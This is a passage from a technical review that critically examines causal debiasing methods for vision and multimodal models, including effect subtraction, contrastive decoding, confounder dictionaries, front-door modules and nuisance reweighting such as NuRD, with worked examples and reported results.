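The TDE had a clearer advantage when the model had to predict the object classes itself, which is when the classes are a mediator. When the model was given only the objects' positions, mean recall was 13.1% for the TDE, 12.0% for the TE and 8.0% for the baseline. Zero-shot recall was 3.4% for the TDE, 1.4% for the TE and 2.2% for the baseline. These numbers are small, but they are the experiment's best evidence that the choice of causal effect matters.

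The large drop in ordinary recall means the model agreed with the annotators much less often. Tang and colleagues offer two reasons. Annotators often write a simple label such as "on" when a more specific one is also true, and the TDE tends to predict actions rather than vague prepositions. In the cases where only the baseline matched the annotators, Tang and colleagues found that the TDE had mostly replaced common labels with more specific ones, such as "standing on".

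This breakdown shows which labels changed, but not how often the new ones were true. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the TDE sometimes goes too far, for example by describing a pole as "holding" a sign. A separate test suggests that the new labels carry more information. The researchers used captions to search 1,000 scene graphs for the matching picture. The right picture was in the top 20 for 11.6% of searches with the baseline, 15.9% with the TE and 17.0% with the TDE.

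### Subtraction in multimodal language models

Newer models that handle text and images usually have no separate question branch to subtract. *Beyond Spurious Signals* instead creates inputs that contain only the suspected bias. In its sarcasm dataset, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs occur unusually often in sarcastic posts. One language model picks out the words that matter to the meaning, and the researchers mask them. They use a model's attention to find and alter the important parts of the image. The model then makes three predictions, and the corrected probabilities are

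p̃ = p₀ − α p_i − β p_t

Here p₀ comes from the full post, p_i from the leftover image alone and p_t from the leftover text alone. The researchers choose weights α and β between 0 and 1 to maximise performance on validation data. They describe the result as an NDE, but because the weights are tuned, it is a compromise between the ordinary prediction and a causal effect.

Subtraction raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL model with 7 billion parameters on sarcasm from 86.74% to 87.68%. On a sentiment dataset, accuracy rose from 69.79% to 71.46%, but the average F1 score across classes, which combines precision and recall, fell from 61.15 to 60.68.

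A more elaborate version trains separate "expert" models to give the wrong answer when given only the leftover image or text. A router then chooses which experts to use for each post. This version reached 88.42% on sarcasm and 72.08% on sentiment. However, the router identified only 6.5% of the posts that needed image debiasing and 13.3% of those that needed text debiasing. With an ideal router, sarcasm accuracy would have been 92.40%, but that router uses the correct answers to choose experts, so the figure is little evidence of what a real router could achieve.

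*Beyond Spurious Signals* also lists two limits of the method. It may misidentify which content is spurious, and it assumes that simple subtraction can remove bias even though the model combines text and images in nonlinear ways. We cannot tell from gains of one or two points whether the models now rely less on mugs and weather.

A more widely used relative is *visual contrastive decoding*, which aims to stop models from describing objects that aren't there. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) presents it alongside the methods of Tang, Niu and their colleagues as another form of subtraction. At each step, the model scores the possible next words once with the real picture v and once with a noisy copy v*:

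new score = z(v) + α (z(v) − z(v*))

The term in brackets resembles a TIE, with the noisy picture as the reference value. The noise is meant to make the model rely on its priors, so the subtraction should favour words that depend on the real picture.

### A constant that works as well

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested this on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the correct answers are "yes". On one set of pictures, the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of the questions. Contrastive decoding raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set, the model already answered "yes" to 54.0% of the questions. Contrastive decoding raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

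The noisy pictures made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting their scores shifted its answers towards "yes". Whether this helped depended on the model's existing bias towards "yes" or "no". Yin and colleagues then tried a sham method that changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two answers' probabilities are close. Without using the noisy pictures, it scored 89.6% on the first set, higher than contrastive decoding.

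Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the same model more closely in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, using 9,000 POPE questions. They compared three methods, each of which subtracts a different set of scores: those obtained with a noisy picture, a misleading instruction, or only the least informative parts of the picture. For each method, they calculated the average push towards "yes" or "no" and applied that same push to every question.

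| What the second run changes | Accuracy with subtraction (%) | Accuracy with the average push (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the picture | 85.04 | 86.48 |
| Misleading instruction | 85.04 | 84.93 |
| Least informative parts of the picture only | 85.89 | 86.43 |

The unmodified model scored about 85.5%. The best constant push scored 86.86%, although Bendre and colleagues chose it using the same questions they scored it on. The average pushes in the table don't have this problem because calculating them doesn't require the correct answers. For two of the three methods, accuracy improved when the researchers removed everything specific to the question.

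They also checked whether the subtraction distinguished mistaken "yes" answers from correct ones. On their measure, 0.5 is chance. The noisy-picture method scored 0.52 and the others 0.64 and 0.69. A correction built to target mistakes scored about 0.89, so the test could have detected a useful signal. The scores of 0.64 and 0.69 indicate some selectivity, but too little to improve many answers. The noisy-picture method pushed 96.5% of the mistaken answers further towards "yes".

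Subtraction did no better when models wrote captions. LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 57.2% of its captions under the noisy-picture method. Replacing the subtracted difference with random noise of similar size reduced this to 51.4%. Choosing the most probable word at each step, known as *greedy decoding*, gave 50.0%. Greedy decoding also beat the two subtraction methods tested on captions with two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

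Many earlier studies had compared contrastive decoding with random sampling from the model's probabilities. Contrastive decoding usually comes with a rule that excludes improbable words, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. Both research groups found that this rule alone produced much of the apparent benefit.

These experiments show that a formula can look like a causal effect and improve a benchmark without responding to the bias it is meant to remove. They do not prove that Niu and colleagues' subtraction is equally uninformative, because they cover a few models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and because contrastive decoding, unlike the 2020 methods, has no branch trained to capture the bias.

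### Controls for the causal explanation

Each of the other explanations above suggests a control.

| Other explanation for the gain | Control | Result that favours the causal path |
|---|---|---|
| Training with extra branches improved the model | Use the same trained network without subtraction | Subtraction still improves accuracy |
| The method favours answers that were rare in training | Test one trained model where the usual answers are common, balanced and rare | Accuracy is similar in all three cases |
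| The method shifts all answers in one direction | Subtract the average correction for each answer and type of question | The correction specific to each input works better |
| Any disturbance of that size would help | Replace the correction with matched random noise | Noise does not help |
| The settings fit the test set | Choose the reference value and weights on separate data | The gain remains |
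| The second run measures something other than the suspected bias | Deliberately strengthen or weaken the bias in the training data | The subtracted scores change accordingly |

In the last and most direct control, researchers could train one model on photographs in which 95% of bananas are yellow and another on photographs in which half are, keeping everything else the same. The subtracted score for "yellow" should be much higher in the first model. They could then ask both models the same question about matched pictures of yellow and green bananas, as Teney and colleagues recommend for testing whether answers follow the picture. It would also help to count the correct answers that subtraction makes wrong, which Yin and colleagues want future studies to report.

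For scene graphs, the most useful comparison would be between the TDE and a fixed correction for each relationship label, both adjusted to the same ordinary recall. If the TDE still did better on combinations absent from training, the likely reason would be that it uses the actual object classes.

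## Can a network adjust for confounders it infers from its own features?

Subtraction tries to switch off one path inside a model, while other methods try to keep confounding out of what the model learns. When the confounder has been measured, the back-door formula does this by averaging predictions over the confounder's groups, weighting each group by its overall share. Photographs rarely come with a record of why their contents occur together, so these methods infer the groups from the network's own features.

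### A dictionary of contexts

*Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that newer systems still follow. Its network, VC R-CNN, learns features for an object X by predicting the class of another object Y in the same photograph. Ordinary training would pick up accidental associations. For example, keyboards and mice often appear on tables, so a network may link them because of the table rather than the computer.

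The researchers treat the surrounding objects as the confounder Z. They first tried the back-door formula on the true labels of MS-COCO, a dataset with 80 object classes. The formula gave a lower probability of a sink given a hair dryer than plain co-occurrence did, because the usual bathroom objects no longer dominated the average.

The network version has three steps:

1. Average the features of all training examples of each class. The 80 averages form the *confounder dictionary*. (Other systems build the entries by clustering similar features.)
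2. Treat each entry z as a group, and compute scores f(x, z) for the possible classes of Y.
3. Average over the entries and turn the result into probabilities.

An exact average needs a separate softmax for every entry. To save time, the researchers average the scores first and apply the softmax once:

Σ_z P(z) softmax(f(x, z)) ≈ softmax(Σ_z P(z) f(x, z))

This shortcut is the *normalised weighted geometric mean*. The right-hand side equals the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The back-door formula requires the ordinary mean, which can be quite different. Suppose two equally likely contexts give a yes-or-no answer scores of −4 and 2. The probabilities of "yes" are 0.02 and 0.88, so the true average is 0.45. Averaging the scores first gives −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27.

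In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. They found that LLaVA's features for "dining table" lie close to those for the objects that most often appear with tables, and they suspect this is why the model reports chairs that aren't there. They built dictionaries that hold an average representation for each object class, and used them both where image features enter the language model and in its final layer.

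### What is left of the adjustment?

Suppose the score is linear, f(x, z) = W₁x + W₂z. Averaging over z gives

W₁x + W₂z̄

where z̄ is the average dictionary entry. Since z̄ is the same for every photograph, the second term just adds a fixed number to each class's score. Any ordinary network can learn such a number without a dictionary. The linear score and the shortcut have together removed the adjustment.

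An experiment with VC R-CNN fits this algebra. When Wang and colleagues weighted the entries by their overall frequencies, captions based on the features scored 128.9 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, and question-answering accuracy was 67.2%. Features trained on plain co-occurrence, with no intervention, gave 128.6 and 67.4%. The full system did better on both, with 131.6 and 67.7%.

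The full system multiplies each frequency by an attention weight that depends on the features of Y. It gives "stop sign" a weight of 0.97 for a bus and a person, and "toaster" a weight of 0.75 for a sink and a dining table. These associations are sensible, but the formula requires overall frequencies. Y is also the object whose class the network predicts, so the weights depend partly on the outcome.

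In Causal-LLaVA the weights depend on the input, which Hu and colleagues present as an advantage over static ones. The job-training example shows the cost. Equal weights for motivated and unmotivated participants, whose employment rates were 70% and 40%, gave the correct 55%. Weights of 80 to 20, the mix among participants, take us back to the raw 64%. In general,

Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z | x) = P(Y | x)

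so the more closely the weights follow the contents of the picture, the closer the result comes to the ordinary conditional probability that the method was supposed to replace.

Even with exact weights and an exact average, VC R-CNN's training would be a problem, because the model is trained to make its averaged prediction match the observed labels. In the records, 64% of participants found work, so a flexible model trained on them will learn to output 64%, whatever averages it computes along the way. To get 55%, we have to first estimate the 70% and 40% rates from people whose motivation we know, then average them. VC R-CNN never assigns a training example to one of its groups, so it can't estimate the separate rates.

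### Is a cluster of features a confounder?

A confounder influences the treatment, but a network computes its clusters from a photograph that already exists, so a cluster can at best be a proxy for whatever influenced the photograph. VC R-CNN relies on this defence, treating toasters and refrigerators as signs of a kitchen rather than as the hidden cause. Adjusting for an imperfect proxy generally leaves some confounding in place.

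It also violates positivity if the photograph determines the cluster. The same photograph then never occurs with any other cluster, so we have no data for P(Y | x, z) at the other values of z. Grouping photographs by hand has a milder version of this problem because, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, it is hard to find a fish in the sky. In their tests, an existing method that trains across groups of photographs worked about equally well with two to four broad groups, but its accuracy dropped sharply when every context had its own group.

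Broad groups can also capture features that the classifier needs. In one dataset, all the birds photographed in the sky have their wings spread, so a classifier that adjusts for the group of sky photographs also adjusts for spread wings and may stop using wings to recognise birds. The wings are a mediator, part of how the image's content leads to the right label.

Adjusting for a mediator can remove an entire effect, as the training programme shows. Suppose the programme raises the share of people with a certificate from 20% to 80%. Whether or not they took part, 70% of people with a certificate find work, compared with 40% of people without one. The programme then raises employment from 46% to 64%, but if we compare only people with the same certificate status, we find no effect.

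Wang and colleagues are right about the danger, but their formula doesn't capture it. They write the faulty average as

Σ_s Σ_m P(Y | X, s, m) P(m | X, s) P(s)

with s for the context and m for the mediator. Summing over m turns this into Σ_s P(Y | X, s) P(s), the ordinary back-door formula for s, which keeps the mediator's effect. The damage occurs when the groups combine s and m and we weight them by their overall frequencies P(s, m), because m then no longer responds to X.

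Their own module, CaaM, tries to separate the two. It gives each feature an attention weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the feature goes to the useful part of the representation. The rest goes to a second part meant to capture the context. Training alternates between teaching the useful part to predict the label equally well in every group of images and regrouping the images so that predictions from the context part differ as much as possible between groups. Unlike a dictionary, CaaM assigns training images to groups.

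CaaM reached 46.6% accuracy on photographs of animals in rare or new contexts, compared with 42.5% for ordinary attention and 45.8% for CaaM with groups based on human labels of the context. However, its training can only sort features by how stable their relationship with the label is, so the method works only if the useful features are also the stable ones. If spread wings are a good clue in one group and useless in another, CaaM will tend to treat them as context.

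### Which paths are back-door paths?

A back-door path from X to Y begins with an arrow pointing into X, as in X ← S → Y. Papers on deep learning use the term loosely. *Causality is all you need* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the single arrow from the confounder to X. That is mostly a difference in wording, but *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mixes up two different graphs.

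CausalProto diagnoses skin lesions from photographs. X is the photograph, Y is the diagnosis, and S stands for artefacts such as a ruler at the edge of the picture. The CausalProto paper begins with Y ← S → X, which contains a back-door path, but later describes S → X → Y as the back-door path to block. In that chain, the artefact changes the photograph and the photograph changes the diagnosis, which is how a trained classifier might react to a ruler. Setting X from outside cuts the arrow from S to X, so there is nothing left to adjust for.

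Intervening on the photograph X is useful only if Y is a judgement that a person or network makes after looking at it. If Y is the disease itself, Y causes the photograph's appearance, and editing the photograph doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. P(Y | do(X)) is then just the overall frequency of the disease, the same for every patient.

### Substitute confounders

Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, start from a biased model that answers questions about images. They compress its features with a small autoencoder, cluster the compressed versions into a dictionary, and treat the entries as substitutes for the unobserved confounders. Each feature then gets the weight

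w = 1 − its average similarity to the dictionary entries

so features that resemble the supposed confounders count for less. The reasoning is that a small network keeps only the simplest patterns, and shortcuts tend to be simple. But correct clues can be simple as well. Someone who asks about the colour of a ball needs a model that notices colour. Patil and colleagues report gains of up to 2.2% on VQA-CP from their methods.

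Statisticians have argued about a more formal version of this idea, the *deconfounder*, which Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). It is meant for problems in which many causes affect one outcome, as the actors in a film affect its takings. A confounder that affects several causes should also affect the correlations between them. The deconfounder therefore looks for a hidden variable given which the causes are independent of one another, and adjusts for it. Wang and Blei assume that no hidden confounder affects only one cause.

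Alexander D'Amour (2019) answered with two counterexamples in *On Multi-Cause Approaches to Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, and showed that the effects are not identified without further assumptions. One difficulty is again positivity, because if the causes reveal the hidden variable exactly, we never see the same causes with a different value of it. If they don't, several values of the effect may fit the data.

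Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) objected to the central step of the argument because making the causes independent of one another does not make them jointly independent of the confounder. In an invented example, a hidden coin toss U decides the outcome, so Y = U. Two causes are equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1) when U = 0, and equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0) when U = 1. Neither cause affects Y. The causes are independent across the whole dataset, so a search for a hidden variable behind their correlations has no correlation to explain. Yet Y is 1 exactly when the causes differ, so an analyst would conclude that they determine it.

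Wang and Blei replied that the published counterexamples violate the assumptions of their theory, which they restated more precisely. The dispute is therefore partly about how strong those assumptions are. Networks that cluster their own features have less theoretical support than the deconfounder, because their designers usually offer no comparable argument that the clusters contain the confounder. *Weakly-Supervised Video Object Grounding via Causal Intervention* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2021) similarly criticises an earlier video method, which used principal component analysis to obtain its substitute confounder, for relying on "many strict assumptions". The paper's own method treats the objects that appear together in a video as the confounder and learns a substitute for them from the accompanying text.

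The task is much easier when somebody has measured the confounder. Elias Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, used coloured handwritten digits, where the colour of every image is known. The last layer before a classifier's output tends to have a roughly linear relationship with the labels, so Chaibub Neto could use linear regression to estimate how much of each feature comes from the digit and how much from the colour, then remove the colour's share. This depends on the linear model being adequate and would fail if every 3 were red, but both problems can be checked for because the colours are in the data.

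### The front door

Pearl's *front-door adjustment* can remove confounding without measuring the confounder. It needs a mediator M that meets three conditions:

- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y.
- No back-door path from X to M is open.
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The formula is then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(Y | m, x′) P(x′)

Take a new version of the training programme, in which motivation is unmeasured and the programme helps people only by giving them certificates. Half the population enrols. Certificates go to 80% of participants and 20% of the others, regardless of motivation. The employment rates are

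| | With certificate | Without certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66% | 46% |
| Others | 54% | 34% |
| Average of the two groups | 60% | 40% |

The raw employment rates are 62% for participants and 38% for the others, but part of this 24-point gap exists because participants are more motivated. The inner sum in the formula gives the bottom row, which has the same mix of motivation with and without a certificate. Employment would therefore be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56% if everyone enrolled and 44% if nobody did, so the programme raises employment by 12 points.

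*Causal attention* modules imitate this formula inside a network. In the version by Xu and colleagues, one attention step over the current input represents the mediator. A second step compares the input with a dictionary of clustered training features, which represents x′. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design in DCAN, a system that estimates personality from videos. DCAN adjusts for age, gender and race with a back-door module, then for unmeasured influences such as mood with a front-door module.

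Both designs weight each x′ by attention computed from the current input, but the formula requires weighting by the overall frequency P(x′). DCAN's graph also violates the second condition, because its hidden confounders affect both the video and the mediator.

A more basic problem is that the method targets confounding between a video and its correct label, so the mediator has to carry the video's effect on that label. The network's features can't do this for training videos, because people assigned the labels before the network saw the videos. A hidden layer can easily intercept every path from a video to the network's own answer, but that is a different effect from the one the method needs.

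Xu and colleagues train a network to learn a weight for each of three causal graphs: one with no confounder, one suited to the back-door formula and one suited to the front-door formula. However, better predictions are weak evidence for a graph, because different graphs can fit the same observations equally well.

### A chain of reasoning as the mediator

Several prompting methods treat a language model's written reasoning as the front-door mediator between the question and the answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* that the assumptions behind earlier methods of this kind may not hold for every task. Their method, ACPS, therefore uses a classifier to choose between the standard front-door formula and a version that also conditions on outside knowledge. It also replaces long chains of reasoning with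 short sketches, which take less compute to generate.

ACPS generates many sketches for a question, clusters them, and takes one from each cluster. For each of these, it asks the model for several answers, with worked examples similar to that sketch in the prompt. An answer's score is

Σ_k (share of sketches in cluster k) × (share of answers from cluster k that agree)

This is a weighted vote. Li and colleagues derive it by treating the question as a constant, which lets them drop the sum over other questions. But that sum is the part of the front-door formula that removes confounding. Without it, the formula becomes Σ_r P(r | q) P(A | r, q) = P(A | q), the ordinary conditional probability, where r is the reasoning. In the training example, dropping the sum in the same way gives 62% instead of 56%.

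It isn't clear that there was any confounding to remove. Li and colleagues treat biases from pretraining as a hidden common cause of the question and the answer. But the user chooses the question after the model's weights are fixed, so the weights don't influence the question. Typing it in is already an intervention. Any bias in the answer is therefore part of the question's effect, and a correct estimate of that effect would include it.

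The written reasoning probably doesn't carry the whole effect either. The model's input usually still includes the question when it answers, so the question can influence the answer directly. Li and colleagues mention that models often begin their reasoning correctly and then go wrong at the last step, which could be a sign of direct influence. They also cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which misleading hints in the prompt led models to write plausible arguments for wrong answers and reduced accuracy by up to 36%. In those cases some of the bias may pass through the reasoning, and the front-door formula would not remove it. Researchers could measure the direct effect by keeping the reasoning fixed while adding or removing the hint.

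ACPS improved results, though the models were small or old. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it answered 61.3% of questions exactly right on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts. A majority vote over ordinary chains of reasoning got 54.7%. ACPS's accuracy fell to 55.9% without the weighting and to 59.2% with randomly chosen examples. A better vote and more relevant examples could explain these differences without any deconfounding.

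### Do the modules help for other reasons?

A module that doesn't adjust for a confounder may still act as a *regulariser*, discouraging a network from relying too heavily on a few patterns. CausalProto is a plausible example. Jia and colleagues say they use the softmax shortcut, but their formula averages the probabilities themselves over 50 learned entries, so the average doesn't collapse into a constant. This resembles averaging diagnoses made under 50 different sets of artefacts, which could make the result steadier even if the entries are not confounders.

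Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system, show how much the modules contribute:

| System and measure | Without the module | Partial or altered version | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC R-CNN, caption score | 128.6 | 127.5 (random dictionary) | 131.6 |
| CaaM, accuracy in rare or new contexts | 42.5% | 43.4% (random groups) | 46.6% |
| CausalProto, balanced accuracy on HAM10000 | 77.0% | 78.4% (less varied entries) | 80.5% |
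| DCAN, accuracy on CFI-V2 | 0.915 | 0.916 (back-door module only) | 0.921 |

VC R-CNN's gains depend on the contents of its dictionary and CaaM's on the choice of groups, so extra parameters alone don't explain them. The evidence for DCAN is mixed. Removing both of its modules lowered accuracy slightly but raised the share of variance explained from 0.5446 to 0.5454. Zhu and colleagues also found smaller differences between demographic groups than in earlier systems, but their ablations measured accuracy rather than fairness.

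Causal-LLaVA's gains are mostly small. With the newer LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on the hardest set of POPE questions rose from 84.2% to 84.6%, and the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 52.1% to 51.4%. The largest improvement was on a test of perception, where the score of an older LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters rose from 711 to 872. For that generation, Hu and colleagues also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the first stage of training, so the module may not account for the whole improvement.

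Researchers could test such modules more directly on coloured digits. Because the colour of each image is known, they could compute the true back-door average and compare it with the module's output. They could then strengthen the link between colour and digit in the training data and see whether the module's correction grows to match.

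## How can training imitate a randomised experiment?

If we know what the nuisance is, we can change the training data so that it no longer predicts the label, rather than inferring the nuisance from clusters of features. In animal photos, for example, we can make the data look as if we had assigned each animal's background at random. The background alone then doesn't help a network predict the label during training.

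### Cows on snow

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs:

| | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 450 | 50 |
| Penguins | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that looks only at the background gets 90% of them right. To break the link, we give each photograph the weight

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

where y is the animal and z the background. Half of all the photographs show cows, but 90% of those on grass do, so a cow on grass gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.556. A cow on snow gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weights for penguins are the other way round. Each of the four cells now has a total weight of 250, and the background classifier is right only half the time. Epidemiologists weight patients in much the same way to make a treatment independent of measured confounders.

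Now take away the 50 cows on snow. For animal and background to be independent, the weighted cells must satisfy

(cows on grass) × (penguins on snow) = (cows on snow) × (penguins on grass)

The right-hand side is zero whatever weights we choose, because the data contain no cows on snow. We could make the left-hand side zero by discarding every cow on grass or every penguin on snow, but that would leave us with no cows or no snow. Weighting therefore cannot fix this failure of positivity.

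Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, even when no cell is empty. This is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about as much information as the weighted dataset. A common estimate is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 360 for our 1,000 photographs. If only 1% of each animal's photographs had the unusual background, each of those would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

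*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem in an experiment on handwritten digits, where each digit usually had its own colour. When 1% of the images had an unusual colour and made up half of every training batch, accuracy on a test without the colour link was 67.2%. When 5% had an unusual colour but made up only 1% of each batch, accuracy was 78.0%. Training on more varied rare examples helped more than frequently repeating a few, which the network can memorise.

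Unlike random assignment, weighting balances only the variables we have measured. Suppose one photographer took all 50 pictures of cows on snow and put a watermark on them. The watermark appears on 10% of the cow pictures before weighting and 50% afterwards, and never on a penguin picture. Weighting has therefore weakened the spurious correlation between animal and background but strengthened the one between animal and watermark.

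### Nuisance-Randomized Distillation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea into an algorithm called Nuisance-Randomized Distillation, or NuRD. They start from a *nuisance-varying family* of settings. In setting D, the label y, nuisance z and image x follow

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) p_D(z | y) p(x | y, z)

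Only the middle factor, how often each animal appears on each background, changes from one setting to another. The overall share of cows stays the same, and so does the way a cow on snow looks. Every background must be possible with every animal. The *nuisance-randomised distribution* replaces the middle factor with the overall frequency of each background in the training data:

p_⊥(y, z, x) = p(y) p_train(z) p(x | y, z)

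NuRD can estimate the nuisance-randomised distribution in two ways. The reweighting version trains a model to predict the label y from the nuisance z, then weights each image by p(y) / p(y | z), using the model's estimate of p(y | z). An image must be weighted by a model that wasn't trained on it, since a model that was could have memorised the label. The generative version trains an image generator, then draws an animal and a background independently and generates a picture of the two together.

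Randomising is not always enough, because some features mix the label with the nuisance. Puli and colleagues give an example with two measurements:

x₁ = y − z + noise

x₂ = y + z + noise

If we add x₁ and x₂, z cancels and we get a clean measure of y. But if x₁ is noisier than x₂, a model trained on randomised data will rely more on x₂, and some of z will remain in its prediction. This does little harm while z is random, but when z is strongly related to y, it can make the model worse than one that ignores the image.

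NuRD therefore looks for an *uncorrelating* representation r(x). This means that, in the randomised distribution, someone who already knows r(x) learns nothing more about the label from the nuisance:

y ⊥ z | r(x)

The sum x₁ + x₂ meets this condition. Predictions from an uncorrelating representation depend only on p(y) and p(r(x) | y, z), which are the same throughout the family. Puli and colleagues prove that, measured by the average log probability of the correct label, such predictions are at least as good in every setting as guessing from the overall label frequencies.

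Their main theorem concerns the best choice of r(x). Suppose that once we know one uncorrelating representation and the nuisance, the other uncorrelating representations add nothing about the label. That representation then does at least as well as all the others in every setting, and any uncorrelating representation with as much information about the label does equally well. The *distillation* step can therefore search for the most informative one using the randomised data alone. The theorem doesn't show that this representation beats models outside the set, and where cows do stand on grass, a model that uses the grass will often do better.

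In practice, a network can get stuck on a useless representation. A feature that records only whether there is snow is uncorrelating, because snow says nothing about the animal after randomisation. Adding a little information about the animal may at first increase the penalty for dependence by more than it improves the predictions. Puli and colleagues avoid this trap by also requiring r(x) to be independent of z. The two conditions together are equivalent to *joint independence*, (y, r(x)) ⊥ z, so NuRD maximises

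E[log p(y | r(x))] − λ I([y, r(x)]; z)

where I is the mutual information, which is zero only under independence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second network, the critic, estimates I during training. The stricter condition has a price, since information about the nuisance can sometimes help a model to interpret the rest of the image.

The experiments used two classes of equal size, so guessing gives 50%. In each test, the researchers reversed the training correlation.

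| Task | Nuisance given to NuRD | Ordinary training (%) | NuRD, generative (%) | NuRD, reweighting (%) | Reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated measurements | z itself | 39 | 58 | 58 | 62, best linear uncorrelating representation |
| Coloured digits | Brightest pixel | 10 | 68 | 75 | 75, best possible without colour |
| Waterbirds | Border of the picture | 66 | not reported | 83 | 90, trained on data without the link |
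| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Border of the picture | 37 | 41 | 61 | not available |

Waterbirds consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land and water. Using the border as the nuisance is clever because nobody has to label the backgrounds or cut out the birds. But the border is only a proxy. The X-rays, for example, came from two sources, and a scanner leaves traces across the whole image, including the lungs. The improvement from 37% to 61% is large, but 61% is still poor for a diagnosis.

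The generative version does worse partly because it needs convincing pictures. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on its pictures did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the training set was small. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, try to improve the generator itself by using the weight p(y) / p(y | z) to fine-tune diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. They state both of the assumptions that the weights need: positivity, and no unobserved factor behind the correlation. At each step, the new training target is

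old prediction + η w (true noise − old prediction)

Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that the error on the balanced distribution falls as long as η is below 2 divided by the largest weight. In our cow example, that limit is 0.4, or 0.04 in the version with weights of 50. The proof also holds when every weight is 1, so it isn't evidence that the weighting helps. Their experiments are better evidence. The two researchers report that training classifiers on their generated data reduced the differences in error between groups.

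### Why an independence penalty needs weights

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They use the same weight as NuRD, P(y)P(v) / P(y, v), where v is the nuisance. They also penalise the difference between the network's representations of images with v = 0 and v = 1. The method assumes that some part of the image carries all the information about the label and is unaffected by the nuisance, so it doesn't need NuRD's extra condition for mixed features.

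A penalty of this kind is misleading without the weights. In our original photographs, a feature that recognises cows perfectly is active in 90% of the pictures on grass and 10% of those on snow, so the penalty would discourage it as if it detected the background. In the weighted data, the feature is active in half of the pictures on each background, so the penalty would not discourage it.

Makar and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays by removing many of the healthy women from the training data, so that 90% of women had pneumonia and 90% of men did not. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

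| Training | Test with the same link to sex | Test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination performed best when the link disappeared, and it lost almost no performance when the link remained. Ordinary training did surprisingly badly even in the first test, where the shortcut still worked, so relying less on the shortcut can't explain all of the improvement.

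This method was designed for a single yes-or-no nuisance variable. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) handles continuous and multi-dimensional ones by shuffling the labels and computing weights by comparing the shuffled and original data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights images individually rather than by cell, so a water bird against a mix of land and water can keep a fairly high weight even though the dataset counts it as a typical example.

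### When nobody has labelled the nuisance

Experimenters in a trial know what they are assigning, but a photograph collection often has no record of the nuisance. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that images and labels alone are not enough to make up for this. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings in which a model based on the randomised distribution would be 90% accurate in every setting, but the algorithm does no better than chance in at least one. The proof constructs two families that have different nuisances and meaningful features but identical training data. An algorithm cannot tell from the data which family it is dealing with, and no model can do well in both.

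Methods that work without attribute labels therefore need another source of knowledge. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, assume that images which share an unlabelled attribute lie close together in an ordinary network's representation. They cluster the images within each class and give more weight to small clusters with high losses. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women, this raised hair-colour accuracy in the worst-performing group from 41.0% to 82.5%. *Group DRO*, which uses the gender labels to focus training on the worst group, reached 87.9%. The assumption suits gender in these photographs, but a subtler nuisance attribute might not form clusters.

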